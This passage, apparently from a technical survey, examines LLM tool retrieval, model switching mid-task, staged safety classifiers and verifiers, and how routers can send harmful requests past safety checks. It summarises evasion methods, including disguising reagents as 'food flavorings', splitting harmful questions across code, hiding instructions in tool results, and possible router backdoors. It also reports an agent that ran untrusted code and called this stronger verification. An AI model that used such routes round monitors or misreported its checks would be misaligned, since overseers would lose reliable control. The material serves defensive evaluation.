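Listing every tool soon becomes impractical. In an example from *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), 58 tool definitions took up about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read a request. Accuracy also falls as the list grows. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models lost about ten percentage points between 10 tools and 100, with Gemini 2.0 Flash falling from 98.4% to 88.2%.

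Retrieval shortens the list but can leave out the right tool:

P(right tool) = P(retrieved) × P(picked, if retrieved)

*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) found that retrieval put the needed tools on the shortlist 65% of the time with 200 tools and 44% with 2,000. With 2,000 tools, even an agent that always picked correctly from the shortlist would be right at most 44% of the time. One cause is that similar tools crowd out the right one, which *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) observed as a library grew from 100 to 500 tools. *ToolSearcher* (2026) compared several methods, and all of them got worse as the number of tools rose from 4,000 to 8,000 and again to 16,000.

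A good fallback matters as much here as it did for SATzilla. With 2,000 tools and no limit on retries, the retrieval system in *Beyond Plain MCP* solved four of ten tasks and took 223 seconds on average. When the designers limited it to one retry over the full catalogue and at most two further calls, it solved nine and took 16 seconds per task. A design in which the agent writes code to call tools also solved nine. Listing all 2,000 tools exceeded the model's input limit. Ten tasks are too few to rank the designs, but the difference in time is very large.

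Retrieval scores need a chance baseline. If four of 58 tools suit a task, a random shortlist of 20 includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 83%

so a retriever that reports 85% has achieved almost nothing.

### Why old logs misjudge a change of model

An agent can also change models partway through a task. This avoids the two-point limit Bhatti and Vaddina found for routing before a task starts, but it is much harder to evaluate.

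ASlib works because a solver's runtime doesn't depend on which selector picked the solver. A stored answer to a single question can be reused for the same reason. In an agent's task, however, each action determines what the agent sees next. Suppose the log records a weak model editing a file at step 10. A stronger model might have run the tests first and seen an error message missing from the log. Replaying the log with the stronger model's output inserted at step 10 assumes that every later step would have been the same.

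*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how wrong this is, using software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and two open models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters. One model worked on a bug to the end. Gonuguntla then rebuilt the state of the task at 30% or 70% of the way through and let the other model continue from there. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point, because a model's actions can vary between runs even without a switch. Repeating the earlier actions to rebuild these states produced only one mismatch in 11,702 actions.

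In the table, the change in later actions runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different). The last column shows the share of later situations in which a replay would still have matched reality.

| Switch | Point | Change in later actions: control, switch | Situations still valid: control, switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 0.67, 0.94 | 27%, 3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 0.49, 0.75 | 63%, 34% |
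| Large to small | 30% | 0.23, 0.90 | 74%, 8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 0.16, 0.61 | 86%, 39% |

The switch itself accounts for 0.25 to 0.66 of the change. The rest also occurred in the controls, especially with the small model, whose runs differed even with randomness turned off. Replay can therefore be unreliable even for the model that produced the log. Late switches changed less, probably because more of the work was already done.

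Gonuguntla also compared a replay's predictions with the actual outcomes. They agreed 97% to 100% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. The replay missed all three successes that followed a switch and wrongly predicted success in two other runs, which a rule that always predicted failure would have got right.

Five cases is a very small sample, and the models solved only 0% to 3% of the bugs before any switch. The experiment shows that replay scores situations that would not have arisen, but not how often replay would rank two routers in the wrong order. Results might also differ with stronger agents.

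Statistical corrections exist in principle, such as importance sampling, which weights each logged run by how much more or less likely the new model would have been than the old one to take the same actions. But these weights become useless over a long task. If the new model is half as likely as the old one to take each of 30 logged actions, the run's weight is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. A developer who can't afford live runs for every task should at least branch a sample of tasks, with same-model controls, and check the cheaper method against the results. The same applies to a change of tool, which also alters everything that follows.

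### How errors add up over a task

A small error rate per step can become a large one per task. If each choice is wrong with probability e and the choices are independent, the chance that a task of n steps contains no wrong choice is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a router has a 2% chance of choosing wrongly at each step, and its errors are independent, it will complete about 55% of 30-step tasks without a wrong choice (0.98³⁰). To raise that to 90%, it would need an error rate of about 0.35% per step.

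Whether errors are independent matters a lot. Suppose all the errors fall in one task out of five, where each choice is wrong 10% of the time. The average error rate is still 2%, but 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9³⁰ ≈ 81% of tasks contain no wrong choice. One error can also cause others, if a wrong tool returns misleading data. The average error rate per step doesn't determine how many tasks go wrong, so an evaluator has to measure whole tasks.

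A wrong choice doesn't always ruin a task. The agent may have picked an equally good tool, or it may detect the mistake and try again. If it repairs half of its errors, the share of tasks without a lasting error rises from 55% to 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%. But some calls can't be undone, so they have to be checked beforehand. In one *AgentAbstain* task, seven of the 17 models cancelled a flight before detecting that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

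## Routing to verifiers and safety classifiers

An AI system can check a request before answering it, an answer before showing it, or an agent's action before carrying it out. Using a strong language model for every check is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) warns that monitoring every request with a model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost. Many systems therefore use a router to decide how much checking each item gets.

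### How staged checking works

In the usual design, a checker that needs little compute reads every item and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The system clears items with very low scores, blocks those with very high scores and passes the rest to a checker that needs more compute. The first checker may be a small safety classifier or an activation probe, a tiny classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, as the prefill router did. A probe needs almost no compute. Operators can use answer verifiers in the same way, calling one only when confidence in the answer is low.

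*CT0* (2026), which describes a two-stage model for cybersecurity tasks, gives the average cost per item as

c₁ + p c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and p is the share of items passed on. If the first stage costs a tenth as much as the second and passes on 20%, the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 30% of the cost of running the second stage on everything. Staging stops saving money once p reaches 1 − c₁/c₂, which is 90% here.

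### What a better second stage cannot fix

The main weakness is that the second stage never checks requests that the first stage clears. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 harmful requests arrive and the second stage misses 5% of those it checks.

| First stage's decision | Harmful requests | Get through |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80 | 80 |
| Block | 620 | 0 |
| Pass on | 300 | 15 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **95** |

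Even a perfect second stage would let 80 harmful requests through, because the first stage clears them. Changing the first stage's threshold helps more. If the first stage cleared 40 harmful requests and passed on 340, 57 would get through: the 40 it cleared and 17 that the second stage missed. The operator would also have to recheck more harmless traffic. The second stage's 95% catch rate on the harmful requests it reads overstates the performance of the whole system, which catches 90.5%.

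A two-stage classifier can still miss fewer harmful requests than its second stage would alone. The first stage adds a miss when it clears a harmful request that the second would have caught, but it prevents one when it blocks a harmful request that the second would have missed.

The best argument for staging is that it makes checking all traffic affordable. Suppose the operator can afford to run the strong checker on only 10% of requests. If the operator picks that 10% at random, the checker reads about 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests and catches 95, so 905 get through. If a nearly free first stage chooses the 10% instead, 95 get through.

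### SafeRoute

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *SafeRoute*, an early learned router between two safety classifiers, versions of Llama Guard with one billion and eight billion parameters. They ran both classifiers on labelled examples and marked those that only the large one classified correctly. They then trained the router to recognise such examples from the small classifier's internal activations.

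The router sent 19.7% of items to the large guard. Its average F1 over six test sets was 0.755, compared with 0.672 for the small guard and about 0.750 for the large one. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The researchers published these corrected figures after fixing an error in the small guard's input. On three of the test sets, checking took about half as long as with the large guard alone.

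The gain came mostly from fewer false alarms. On WildGuardMix, a test set with 282 harmful responses, the router missed slightly more of those responses than the small guard did.

| WildGuardMix responses | Harmful responses caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard | 66.3% | 67.8% |
| Large guard | 62.1% | 82.5% |
| SafeRoute | 64.5% | 84.3% |
| Oracle | 74.1% | 90.5% |

The large guard caught less harm than the small one here, so passing it a harmful response could mean missing harm that the small guard had correctly flagged. Over all six test sets, the share of harm caught rose only from about 73% to 74%. An operator who cares mainly about misses should therefore ask for that figure separately.

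Lee and colleagues trained the router only on WildGuardMix, but it recognised the hard cases in four other datasets at least as well as in the test set above. They warn that it may choose badly when the training data doesn't represent the variety of real requests.

### Staged classifiers at AI companies

Anthropic's first published system, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had no stages. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares its own version of that system with three successors. All four target requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last column counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

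| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, about 10% passed on | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, 5.5% passed on | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

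Staging explains only part of the reduction in compute. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third rows, but a newer large classifier accounts for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for staging. The small classifier used 77% of the remaining compute because it processed everything. Replacing it with a probe cut the total by another factor of eight.

The first stage in these systems clears an exchange or passes it to the next stage but never refuses it, so a false alarm only uses some computing time. This let the designers set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests. The low threshold should limit the number of wrongly cleared requests, at least for familiar attacks.

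The tests show no sign that staging weakened the defence, but they can't rank the systems. One success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the 0.019 found for the oldest system. Experts working outside the bounty programme also used automated tools and substantial effort to find attacks on the third system that worked across the forbidden questions.

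Google's system for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks uses both thresholds, so the probe can block requests as well as clear them. Kramár and colleagues found that combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and calling Gemini on about 8% of requests, gave a lower error rate than using either alone. The combination could also miss fewer attacks than Gemini alone while sending Gemini under 10% of requests. The researchers report separately that a combination of the two can beat Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. But the error bars are wide, and the error rate weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

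OpenAI's first stage is a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology, according to a description quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Topic is easier to judge than harm, but an attacker who disguises the topic might avoid the second stage. Attackers of Anthropic's older system got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings".

### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar requests

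A low harm score may only mean that a text lacks the features that were associated with harm in the classifier's training data. A new kind of harmful request may have none of those features, so it can score close to zero, far from the range that triggers a second check.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the best way to damage someone's car. The probe wrongly classified the conversation as low-stakes with near certainty, while a larger model classified it correctly. A rule that sends the most uncertain fifth of requests to the larger model would not have sent this one, because 99 of the 128 requests in the batch ranked as more uncertain. The same rule sent the larger model a report on a wrist scan that the probe had classified correctly, and the larger model got it wrong.

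Their alternative is a second probe that predicts how much the larger model would help:

v = P_large(correct label) − P_probe(correct label)

Each P is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. When 35% of requests could be forwarded, choosing those with the highest predicted v gave an accuracy 2.8 percentage points higher than choosing the most uncertain ones. But the second probe also learns from past examples, so a new kind of harm could mislead both. The method's statistical guarantees assume that new requests resemble the calibration data, as do those of the conformal gates described earlier.

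Confidence scores are especially unreliable on prompts written to evade safety measures. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested WildGuard, an open safety classifier, on such prompts. Its F1 score was 92.8%, but its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 34.9%.

Kramár and colleagues found that Google's probes, when trained on short prompts, did poorly on long ones. A new probe design largely fixed this, but jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult, and their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. They consider large language models more robust than probes to such differences between training and use. In a staged system, the checker that screens all the traffic is therefore often the least reliable on unfamiliar requests.

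Sending more traffic to a larger guard model has limited benefit. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a small classifier with an eight-billion-parameter guard. When the classifier sent 43% of prompts and 35% of responses to the guard, F1 on one benchmark was 77.4% for prompts and 65.0% for responses. Sending 62% and 58% raised F1 only to 81.1% and 70.2%.

Another approach is to train a separate model to predict when a guard is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested this on datasets not used in training. One such model raised accuracy by 14.4 percentage points for the guard Granite Guardian but by only 1.2 for GPT-OSS, and the gains were generally smaller for more accurate guards.

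### Letting every checker read everything

An operator with enough resources can avoid the first stage's blind spot by running all the checkers on everything and letting any of them block. Despite its name, Luo and Han's (2026) *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* studies this layered design, in which no guard's "safe" verdict is final. They tested 19 attacks and 15 defences and recommended three combinations.

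| Combination | Parameters added | Cut in attack success, older models | Cut in attack success, newer models | Harmless prompts refused | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two request guards, a prompt modification and three answer guards | 43.1 billion | 97.4% | 96.3–100% | 7.6–8.0% | 2.16 s |
| Two request guards and two answer guards | 35.1 billion | 94.6% | 92.3–96.1% | 7.2–8.0% | 0.48 s |
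| Two request guards | 7.1 billion | 86.7% | 84.8–90.4% | 1.2% | none |

The refusals come from a test of 250 harmless prompts chosen to look risky, so ordinary users would probably see fewer. Only 13.5% of the harmful goals in the newer-model tests overlapped with the original ones, which is fairly good evidence that these defences cover unfamiliar goals. But the attack techniques were the same five as before, and Luo and Han had selected them against undefended models, so the tests don't show how well the combinations would resist an attack designed for them.

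In the earlier example, the strong checker would also read the 80 requests that the first stage cleared. If it missed 5% of those too, 19 requests (4 + 15) would get through instead of 95. But this assumes that the strong checker is no more likely to miss these 80 requests than the others it reads.

### Mistakes that checkers share

Checkers often fail on the same requests. If the strong checker missed half of those 80, then 40 + 15 = 55 would get through. The SafeRoute results suggest such overlap is realistic. On WildGuardMix, the small guard missed 33.7% of harmful responses and the large one missed 37.9%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same 13% or so of harmful responses (0.337 × 0.379). The oracle's results show that both missed the same 26%, twice as many.

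Luo and Han's results for four answer guards show the same pattern. If the guards failed independently, multiplying their individual failure rates suggests that the attacks would keep about 3% of their original success rate against all four, but they kept 12.4%. The comparison is rough because the rates are averages over five attacks.

Similar training data is one likely cause, since examples missing from one guard's training may be missing from another's. Using different companies' models may not solve this. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier findings that when models from different vendors are both wrong, they usually agree, and that models which share more errors are worse at overseeing one another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that an attacker who exploits a property common to all the checkers can defeat the whole set with the same effort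 as defeating one.

Combining checkers helps more if they use different kinds of information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the predictions of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. For exchanges that the first stage passes to the second, their final system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, instead of letting the second stage overrule the first.

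### Verifying answers

An answer verifier can make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source router that offers AutoMix, a method in which a model estimates the quality of its own answer and hands the request to a stronger model only if the estimate is too low. A model that answers wrongly because of a false belief will probably rely on the same belief when it checks the answer.

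A different model may be little better as a verifier. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that many of the high-risk errors made by groups of three models were unanimous.

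Agreement between a model and its verifier is weak evidence that an answer is right, because both can make the same mistake. Looking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this misses mistakes the models make consistently, since those produce no contradictions.

A verifier is more useful when it has evidence from a source other than the answering model. HaluGate, a component of the vLLM router, checks answers against user-supplied documents or tool-call results. To save computing, a small classifier first decides whether each request needs fact-checking, and 40% to 60% of requests skip the check. A user might ask for a story in which a doctor explains a drug dose. If the classifier treated that request as creative writing, HaluGate would not check the dose.

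Some agents could also call a stronger check when they notice an attack. Bhatti and Vaddina found that an attacker who knows which model is in use can word the instructions hidden in tool results so that the agent is less likely to recognise the attack. This lowered GPT-5.4's recognition rate by 19.6 percentage points. On a shared set of test runs, no attack succeeded under any of four sets of rules limiting the agent's actions.

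### Checking before or after the route is chosen

The vLLM router checks a request for jailbreaks and personal data while it works out the topic and difficulty. The safety checks therefore add delay only if they are the slowest step. If a check finds a problem, the router can reply without contacting any model. The same check can cover every request, whichever model would have answered.

A check at this point can read only what has already arrived. In one attack described by Cunningham and colleagues, the user scatters a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asks the model to reassemble it. The question may become recognisable only once the answer begins. Instructions hidden in a tool's results also arrive too late for this check. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026), from the same project, adds that a classifier which reads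 one message at a time cannot detect an attack spread over several. The router has an optional check that scores every message the user has sent and keeps the highest score.

Routing mistakes can also weaken these checks. The router lets operators vary the strictness by topic, and an example from Liu and colleagues uses a jailbreak threshold of 0.4 for finance and 0.65 elsewhere. A financial request that scores 0.5 would be blocked only if the router recognised the topic. The router computes only the checks that an active rule mentions. When several rules match, by default it follows only the one with the highest priority, so a blocking rule has to rank above every rule that just picks a model.

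A check attached to each model can read the answer as well as the request. Probes have to be attached to a specific model because they depend on that model's internal activity. But if the router sends a request to a model without a check, the request and its answer go unchecked. A new model also needs its own probe and thresholds before it joins the pool.

| Where the check runs | What it can read | What it can miss |
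|---|---|---|
| Before routing, with one threshold | The request and earlier messages | Harm that appears only in the answer or in tool results |
| Before routing, with a threshold for each topic | The same | The same, plus requests whose topic the router gets wrong |
| Attached to each model | The request, the answer and sometimes the model's internal activity | Everything sent to a model that lacks the check |
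| On each tool result and action | Data and commands as they arise | Harm in an answer that uses no tools |

An operator can combine the first and third by applying one fixed threshold to every request and checking the answers of every model in the pool. The answer check adds to the request check. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* found that, under jailbreak attacks, guard models' confidence was generally more reliable when they judged responses than when they judged prompts.

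## Checking whether routing moves work away from safety checks

A check attached to one model covers only the requests that reach that model. A router can therefore make a system less safe without any change to the models or the checks, just by sending harmful requests elsewhere. Let fⱼ be the share of harmful requests that take path j (a model together with its checks), and let sⱼ be the share of those that path j stops. The share of harmful requests that get through is

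H = Σ fⱼ (1 − sⱼ)

The question is whether H can rise because the fⱼ change, while average quality and cost look as good as before.

When harmful requests are rare, a system can mishandle all of them with little effect on its average quality. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful, mishandling every one would lower average quality by at most one percentage point. Average quality could even rise if the score counts a refusal as an unhelpful answer. Few studies record where harmful requests go, so it is harder to establish whether this happens in practice.

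### Where five routers sent harmful prompts

The most direct test is in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, which appeared in 2025 and again at a conference in March 2026. Its benchmark covers coding, mathematics, translation, factual questions, everyday instructions from real chats, privacy and safety. Many of the coding, mathematics and translation requests are deliberately simple, so that a weak model can answer them as well as a strong one. The safety part has 50 harmful prompts, in plain form and in two disguised forms.

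Three of the five routers come from RouteLLM. In the safety test, they chose between GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7B. The other two are commercial products from Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. One chooses between two sizes of Llama 3 and the other between Claude 3 Haiku and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the percentage of requests that each router sent to its strong model.

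| Router | Simple coding | Simple mathematics | Writing | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| BERT classifier | 100 | 98 | 45 | 8 |
| Language model | 92 | 100 | 55 | 48 |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 32 | 70 | 75 | 69.3 |
| Bedrock, Claude models | 30 | 64 | 70 | 10 |
| Random choice | 57 | 50 | 55 | 50 |

The BERT router sent nearly all the simple coding and mathematics questions to the strong model, but on a harder set it sent 75% of the coding questions and 90% of the mathematics questions. The study's summary overstates this as all coding and mathematics.

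Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to every harmful prompt, while GPT-4o refused all the undisguised ones. The matrix-factorisation router sent 48 of the 50 undisguised prompts to Mistral-7B, so about 96% would have drawn a harmful answer. With random routing, about half would have done so, and with GPT-4o handling everything, none would have. However, GPT-4o complied with more than half of the prompts in one of the disguised forms.

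Part of the pattern may come from how the routers handle writing tasks, which harmful prompts resemble more than they resemble mathematics. The matrix-factorisation router also sent most writing to the weak model. But the BERT router and the Bedrock router for Claude models sent far fewer harmful prompts than writing requests to the strong model, which a general tendency to send writing to the weak model can't explain. With so few prompts, the language-model router's 48% can't be distinguished from random choice.

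The commercial results are harder to interpret. The study doesn't report how often either Claude model complied, so Claude 3 Haiku, too, may have refused the 90% of prompts sent to it. The Llama router's 69.3% can't come from 50 prompts but matches 104 out of 150, so it may include the disguised forms, although the text mentions only plain ones.

The researchers found "no concerning behavior" on the privacy data, 200 requests containing personal information, because the router divided them about evenly between the two models. This finding applies only to that data and doesn't show that any of the five routers is safe.

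All the models date from 2023 or 2024. The conference version reports the same models and figures, and no published study appears to have repeated the test on current models. The shares also depend on the threshold. On one set of mathematics questions, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the strong model's share from 100% to zero. The study didn't vary the threshold for harmful prompts.

### Routers that gained on average but not on security

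In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 12 open models, each with 12 limits on answer length, on ordinary requests and security requests. A good answer to a security request refuses harm, resists malicious instructions, protects private data or avoids bias. They then scored routers on 2,753 requests from sources absent from training, where 0 means doing no better than random choice at the same cost and 100 means matching the oracle.

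| Router | All requests | Ordinary requests | Security requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR (linear version) | 27.7 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| CARROT, nearest neighbours | 23.7 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| R2-Router | 15.6 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| CARROT, linear | 14.8 | 27.1 | −9.1 |
| MIRT | 7.3 | 25.8 | −15.4 |

Each of these routers predicts a single kind of quality. All five gained on ordinary requests, but on security requests two did no better than random and two did worse. Security requests made up 64% of this test. In a real service they would be rare, so the overall score would be close to the score for ordinary requests and would not reveal the failure.

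The scores compare the routers with random choice, so they don't show whether the routers beat a fixed model. The CARROT routers and MIRT couldn't limit answer length, and the scoring treats them as choosing at random at any cost they couldn't reach. That pulls their scores towards zero but can't make them negative.

The study also shows that stronger models are not always safer. Foundation-Sec-8B, a small model specialised in security, ranked first of 12 on security and ninth on ordinary requests. The much larger Qwen3.5-27B ranked ninth on security and fourth on ordinary requests. Sending harmful requests to a cheaper model can therefore reduce harm in some pools, so the sⱼ must be measured rather than inferred from price.

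### Harmful requests that look easy

A router trained to judge difficulty may send a harmful request to a weak model because the request is short and plainly worded. *RerouteGuard* recorded the scores that the four RouteLLM routers gave to 250 harmful prompts before any rerouting attack. The table shows the median scores, with higher scores favouring the strong model.

| Requests | BERT | Matrix factorisation | Similarity-weighted | Language model |
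|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 0.587 | 0.245 | 0.224 | 0.203 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.552 | 0.262 | 0.229 | 0.336 |
| Open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | 0.506 | 0.160 | 0.221 | 0.113 |
| Harmful prompts | 0.419 | 0.103 | 0.221 | 0.162 |

The BERT and matrix factorisation routers scored the harmful prompts lowest of all. If an operator set either router's threshold to send half of the open-ended questions to the strong model, fewer than half of the harmful prompts would go there. The language-model router, set the same way, would send more than half. The BERT and matrix factorisation routers also sent nearly all harmful prompts to Mistral-7B in the earlier study, which gives the finding some independent support.

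The difference matters because the models were unequally safe. On these prompts, the weak model gave harmful answers 76% of the time and the strong one 10.4%. (The rerouting attacks described earlier can make this worse.)

The cause is less clear. Of the 48 harmful prompts that went to Mistral-7B in the earlier study, 45 closely resembled examples in the router's training data, and the researchers suggest a possible backdoor. Resemblance alone doesn't show that anyone planted those examples. The people whose votes helped train RouteLLM may have preferred an answer to a refusal, which would teach the router that the strong model rarely wins on such requests. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

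According to *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for building conversation routers, existing routers treat every request in isolation. This could add to the problem, because a harmful task that a user splits into several innocent-looking steps may look easy at every step.

### Checks that count as cost or delay

A router can also learn to avoid a check because the check makes a path slower. Suppose path A has a predicted quality of 0.90 and takes 2.5 seconds, of which 0.5 is a safety check. Path B has no check, a predicted quality of 0.87 and a time of 2 seconds. With a penalty of 0.1 per second, the scores are

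A: 0.90 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.65
B: 0.87 − 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.67

The router picks B. If the operator left the check's time out of the penalty, A would score 0.70 and the router would pick A. Counting that time sends a request to B instead of A whenever A's quality is higher by less than 0.05.

Staged checks could make this worse, because they take longest on suspicious requests. If a second stage adds two seconds, path A needs an advantage of 0.25 on the requests that most need checking. Training that counts a blocked request as a failed answer has a similar effect, because path A then appears to perform badly on harmful requests.

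The evidence for this mechanism is mostly argument. *MultiTurnRoute* lists some routers that respond to delay, using queue lengths and recent response times to meet speed targets. Moslem and Kelleher give cost, latency, accuracy and human preference as examples of what difficulty-based routers optimise. They don't list safety among these, though they note that some cascades include safety measures. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a router trained with a delay penalty moves harmful requests away from a safety check.

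Abbas and colleagues argue, also without experiments, that every router in use is a safety policy because it decides how much competence, evidence and oversight each request gets. They point out that an overloaded system may switch off a verifier or shorten the material it reads. A router could then keep choosing the same path while the protection there disappears.

The closest experimental result is about routing inside a single model. *SafeDepth* (2026) describes a router that adjusts the computation for each piece of text at each layer. The researchers first trained the router only to preserve the model's output. When the resulting route gave an unsafe answer, they changed the routing one layer at a time, then one piece of text at a time, to find changes that made the answer to the same request safe. They then used those changes to train the router further. Learning to preserve output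 evidently didn't teach the router which routes were safe, but the experiment had no separate safety check that the router could avoid.

### Harm that appears in only one path's log

A system that records harm only when a check catches it has no record of harm on unchecked paths. In an invented example, 1,000 harmful requests arrive. Path A stops 95% of those it receives and logs what it stops. Path B stops 60% and logs nothing.

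| | 500 on each path | 100 on A, 900 on B |
|---|---|---|
| Let through by A | 25 | 5 |
| Let through by B | 200 | 360 |
| **Total let through** | **225** | **365** |
| Stopped and logged by A | 475 | 95 |
| Stopped by B without a log | 300 | 540 |

The change lets through 62% more harmful answers and cuts logged cases by 80%. An operator who reads only the log would probably conclude that fewer people were making harmful requests. Other statistics might not reveal the increase in harmful answers either. If these 1,000 requests are part of a stream of 100,000 and the other routes stay the same, path A's share of all traffic falls by only 0.4 percentage points, and the additional harmful answers make up 0.14% of all answers.

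*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which this problem could arise. Its router, RouteGuard, chooses among five safety classifiers that specialise in agent behaviour, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. It can choose one classifier, several or none. If it chooses none, the system labels the conversation safe without any classifier reading it. If it chooses the wrong one, that classifier finds nothing in its own area and the system again labels the conversation safe.

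Mo and colleagues tested several routers with the same five specialists on 6,663 conversations from two sources not used in training. With a nearest-neighbour router, the system correctly judged whether a conversation was safe 79.5% of the time, and its F1 for unsafe conversations was 29.5%. With their best router, the figures were 87.1% and 66.3%. These figures imply that the specialists caught roughly 285 unsafe conversations with the nearest-neighbour router and 850 with the better one. Accuracy rose by less than eight points even though the number of unsafe conversations caught roughly tripled, because most of the conversations were safe.

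The main results don't separate unsafe conversations that no specialist read from those that a specialist read but didn't recognize as unsafe. An operator needs that breakdown to know whether to improve the router or the specialists.

### Whether an orchestrator avoids checks by choice

An orchestrator is a language model that assigns parts of a task to other models, tools or checkers. No published study appears to show an orchestrator avoiding safety checks by choice.

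The nearest case is in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a study of how agents' identities affect the orchestrator directing them. In one run, an agent wrote a program module from an old source file and checked its syntax without running it. The orchestrator asked another agent, which it tended to favour, to verify the work. That agent ran the untrusted module, which was more dangerous than checking the syntax, and reported this as stronger verification. The orchestrator adopted that agent's conclusion, and the file happened to be harmless.

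The orchestrator requested a check and then relied on the result, even though the check was badly done. That is a serious failure of judgement, but it isn't evidence that the orchestrator prefers to avoid checks.

To test whether an orchestrator prefers to avoid safety checks, a researcher could offer it two paths with equal quality, price and speed, only one of which includes a check. The paths' names and order would have to vary between runs, because both affect how models choose tools. If the orchestrator favoured the unchecked path only when the check was slow or blocked its work, the delay or blocking would be enough to explain the choice. A preference that remained when everything else was equal would be much more worrying.

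### Routing risky requests to safer models

Routing can also send work to more careful models. OpenAI's Nick Turley, quoted by Willison (2025), described a ChatGPT system that may switch to one when a conversation becomes sensitive.

SCRouter, the design from Zhang and colleagues, does this with two quality estimates. A small probe estimates w, the probability that a request is a security request, and the router scores each option by

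Q = (1 − w) × ordinary quality + w × security

before subtracting a penalty for cost. Suppose one model has an ordinary quality of 0.9 and a security of 0.4, and another has 0.7 and 0.9. At w = 0.9, the scores are 0.45 and 0.88, so the safer model wins. At w = 0.1, they are 0.85 and 0.72, and the less safe model gets the request.

On security requests from familiar sources, the largest version scored 72.0 and the best older router scored 39.1. On security requests from unfamiliar sources, the scores were 47.3 and 19.9. Using one quality model instead of two lowered the largest version's overall score on unfamiliar sources by 10.8 points, so much of the gain came from keeping the two goals separate.

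The weak point is the probe, which recognised 99.6% of security requests from familiar sources but only 74.2% from unfamiliar ones. The router therefore treated about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones as ordinary. Bhatti and Vaddina likewise found little gain from choosing a model for each request when whole categories of harm were missing from the training data.

Using the safest model for everything avoids this weakness but can lead to more refusals of harmless requests. In the 44-model pool that Bhatti and Vaddina studied, the least harmful model refused such requests at 1.62 times the median rate. Sending it only risky requests would spare most users those refusals, provided the router can recognise the risk.

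### Testing check coverage

For each category of harm k and each check, an evaluator can measure

Cₖ = harmful requests in category k that the check examined / all harmful requests in category k

Coverage should be measured for each category of request, because an overall average can hide gaps. With ten equally common categories, 90% coverage could mean that the check examines every request in nine categories and none in the tenth. The test set should include plain harmful requests, disguised ones and conversations that become harmful gradually, along with harmless requests of similar length and topic. If harmful requests reach the check less often than similar harmless ones, the router is sending harmful requests away from the check.

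For checks that run before any answer, the evaluator can measure coverage from a record of the route, without generating harmful text. The prompt set should be fairly large. With 50 prompts, an observed share of 4% is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.5% to about 14%. With 300 prompts in a category, a coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

Developers should repeat the test whenever the router, the pool or the threshold changes. Abbas and colleagues suggest measuring how often a new version changes the type of outcome, such as answering, declining or escalating. Developers can also measure how often it changes which checks run. They should make this comparison on the harmful test set alone, because a change that affects few requests overall can affect many of the harmful ones. In the invented example, the new version changes the path of 40% of harmful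 requests but only 0.4% of all traffic.

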